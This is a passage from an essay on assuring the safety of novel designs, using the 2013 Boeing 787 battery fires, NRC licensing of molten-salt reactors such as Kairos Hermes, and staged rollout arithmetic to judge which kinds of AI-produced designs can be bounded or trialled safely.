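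On January 7, 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The airplane was 18 days past delivery and had flown for 169 hours. The passengers had left, and a mechanic found flames about 3 inches long at the battery. One firefighter suffered minor injuries. On January 16, a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. If Boeing's rate had been correct:

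expected ventings = 52,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.0052

chance of two or more ≈ 0.0052² / 2 ≈ 1 in 74,000

In Boston, a short circuit in one cell had started thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that produce more heat, and the runaway had spread to the other seven cells. Later tests showed why the nail test had been misleading. GS Yuasa had run it at an ordinary temperature without electrically grounding the battery's case. When the investigators repeated it at the battery's maximum operating temperature, runaway spread to every cell. Japanese investigators tested three batteries, and runaway spread in the two whose cases were grounded as on the airplane but not in the ungrounded one.

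Boeing's assessment did not state or justify the assumption about neighboring cells, which made it harder for reviewers to challenge. No document connected each special condition to the assumptions and tests behind it, so the FAA did not notice that nobody had planned a runaway test of the final design. Peter Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, points out that standard battery handbooks already dealt with thermal runaway, so the 787 case is poor evidence that new technology lacks a hazard catalog. The engineers, like the Comet's makers, knew of the hazard but trusted a misleading test.

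The repair had three layers. Boeing reduced the chance that a cell would fail, partly by narrowing the battery's operating voltage range. It added insulation to keep a failure from spreading. It also put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that carries heat and gas out of the airplane. The enclosure bounds the damage whatever makes the cells fail, even if all eight do. The FAA allowed modified airplanes to return to service in April 2013.

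Boeing could have started by showing that its design would limit the consequences if an assumption was wrong. The NTSB cites an industry guideline that suggests this, among other steps, for assumptions whose failure could reduce safety. The pilots' union had also asked the FAA in 2007 to require a way for the crew to put out a battery fire in flight. The FAA replied that its rules aimed to prevent such fires, and it made no change.

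Even an enclosure depends on correct figures for what it has to contain. By the battery's specifications, each cell holds 75 ampere-hours at 3.7 volts:

75 × 3.7 ≈ 278 watt-hours ≈ 1 million joules

Eight cells therefore hold about 8 million joules of electrical energy. A bound protects people only from the quantities that engineers think to include, so an enclosure designed for that amount alone would not account for the heat from the burning electrolyte.

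The FAA still uses the same procedure, for instance in the Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions* for non-rechargeable lithium batteries on Boeing 757s.

### Reactors that nobody has operated

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with new types of reactor. They organize their safety analysis around initiating events, the first upsets that could lead to an accident, such as a stopped pump or a cracked pipe. Decades of operating records supply much of the list of these events for reactors cooled by ordinary water. For a reactor cooled by molten salt, analysts can start from a release of radioactive material and work backward through the barriers that would have to fail. They also apply HAZOP or FMEA to the design and borrow events from the most similar reactors that have run.

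In 2020 the NRC endorsed a procedure of this kind in Regulatory Guide 1.233. Developers estimate how often each sequence of events would occur, down to about once in 2 million years of operation, and compare that frequency with the radiation dose that people nearby would receive. The calculation leaves out any event that nobody has listed. The estimates for listed events may also rely on evidence from parts that worked under other conditions, as Boeing's did.

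US rules also rely on evidence beyond the list. Under a requirement the NRC adopted in 2007, developers of reactors that differ significantly from earlier ones had to either demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, tests or experience, or test a prototype plant. The NRC could impose extra conditions on the prototype's location, safety features and operation. The commission has since written a broader framework, Part 53, for reactors of any technology.

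Kairos Power's Hermes, a molten-salt test reactor that the NRC approved for construction in 2023, combines bounding with staged use. It is designed to produce 35 megawatts of heat, a fraction of what the company plans for its commercial reactors. The safety case used a "maximum hypothetical accident", a postulated release worse than any for which analysts can find a cause. If people outside the site would be safe even then, overlooking an initiating event matters less, provided that the event would not cause a worse release than the one postulated.

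### What the first users can reveal

The 787's small early fleet served as an unplanned first stage. Two ventings in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 airplanes each flying 3,000 hours a year would have about 115 ventings a year. The failures came early, people noticed them at once, and regulators could ground every airplane. Downer credits the safety of jetliners to service experience, which comes from many such lessons.

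The first group has to be large enough to reveal the harm. If a device injures one user in 10,000, releasing it to 100 million people at once would injure about 10,000. By the 3/t rule, a first group of 30,000 users would have about a 95% chance of including at least one injury. With only 1,000 users, the chance would be about 10%, so finding no injuries would be weak evidence of safety. Someone also has to connect the injury with the device, which is hard when the injury is a common illness.

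The method also fails when harm is slow to appear. If a company starts with 1,000 users and grows tenfold each year, it will have 100 million after five years. A harm that takes five years to develop would only then begin to appear in the first 1,000. The damage from CFCs went unnoticed for decades.

Some harms appear only at full scale. A trial of Freon in one city would have released too little gas to affect the ozone layer measurably, however long the trial lasted. Xenon was also easy to miss in the small reactor at Oak Ridge.

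A design that copies itself can spread beyond its first users. One gram of a microbe that doubled every day would become about a tonne in 20 days if nothing limited its growth. Capping the starting quantity would then give no protection, so safety depends on containing the microbe or making it unable to survive outside the laboratory.

Information is even harder to take back. If the user in Wentworth's fusion story had built ten generators and watched them for a decade, all ten might have run perfectly. The danger was that readers could copy the published plans and study them for other purposes. Keeping the plans private would help for a while, but a buyer could learn the design by taking a generator apart.

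### Which AI-made designs this suits

The table applies these methods to several kinds of design that an AI might produce.

| Design | Possible bound or margin | Prospects for staged use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio chip or antenna | Limits on power and heat, with room to spare | Good: most faults appear early, and owners can switch it off |
| Home battery | A limit on stored energy, and a strong enclosure | Good for early failures, poor for slow aging |
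| Medicine | A limit on the dose | Fair: clinical trials can miss rare or late effects |
| Ordinary software | Restricted access to files and networks | Good if the maker can withdraw a bad version |
| Long-lasting chemical | Use only in sealed equipment | Poor once the chemical is in the environment |
| Self-copying organism | Containment, or dependence on a nutrient found only in the laboratory | Poor if a single escape is enough |
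| Published plans for a powerful device | None after publication | None, because nobody can recall them |

The methods suit designs that hold little energy, stay where people put them, fail early if they fail at all, and can be switched off. Most AI-made designs built so far are of this kind, including NASA's antenna and the Princeton radio chips. How people use a design can matter as much as the design itself. A persistent coolant is much easier to approve for a few sealed machines in a factory than for millions of household refrigerators.

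Bounding is least useful when a design's value depends on the quantity being limited. A battery is valuable because it stores energy, so a smaller one is safer but less useful. Yudkowsky's pivotal outputs are the extreme case, because an output that has to change the whole world cannot also have a small worst case.

Staged use may also be too slow for the number of designs that AI produces. If AI systems produced 10,000 new consumer products a year and each needed a trial with 30,000 people, the trials would need 300 million places a year. Regulators could reserve full trials for designs that are hard to bound and approve the rest on limits that an inspector can measure. A product wrongly put in the second group would then reach everyone without a trial.
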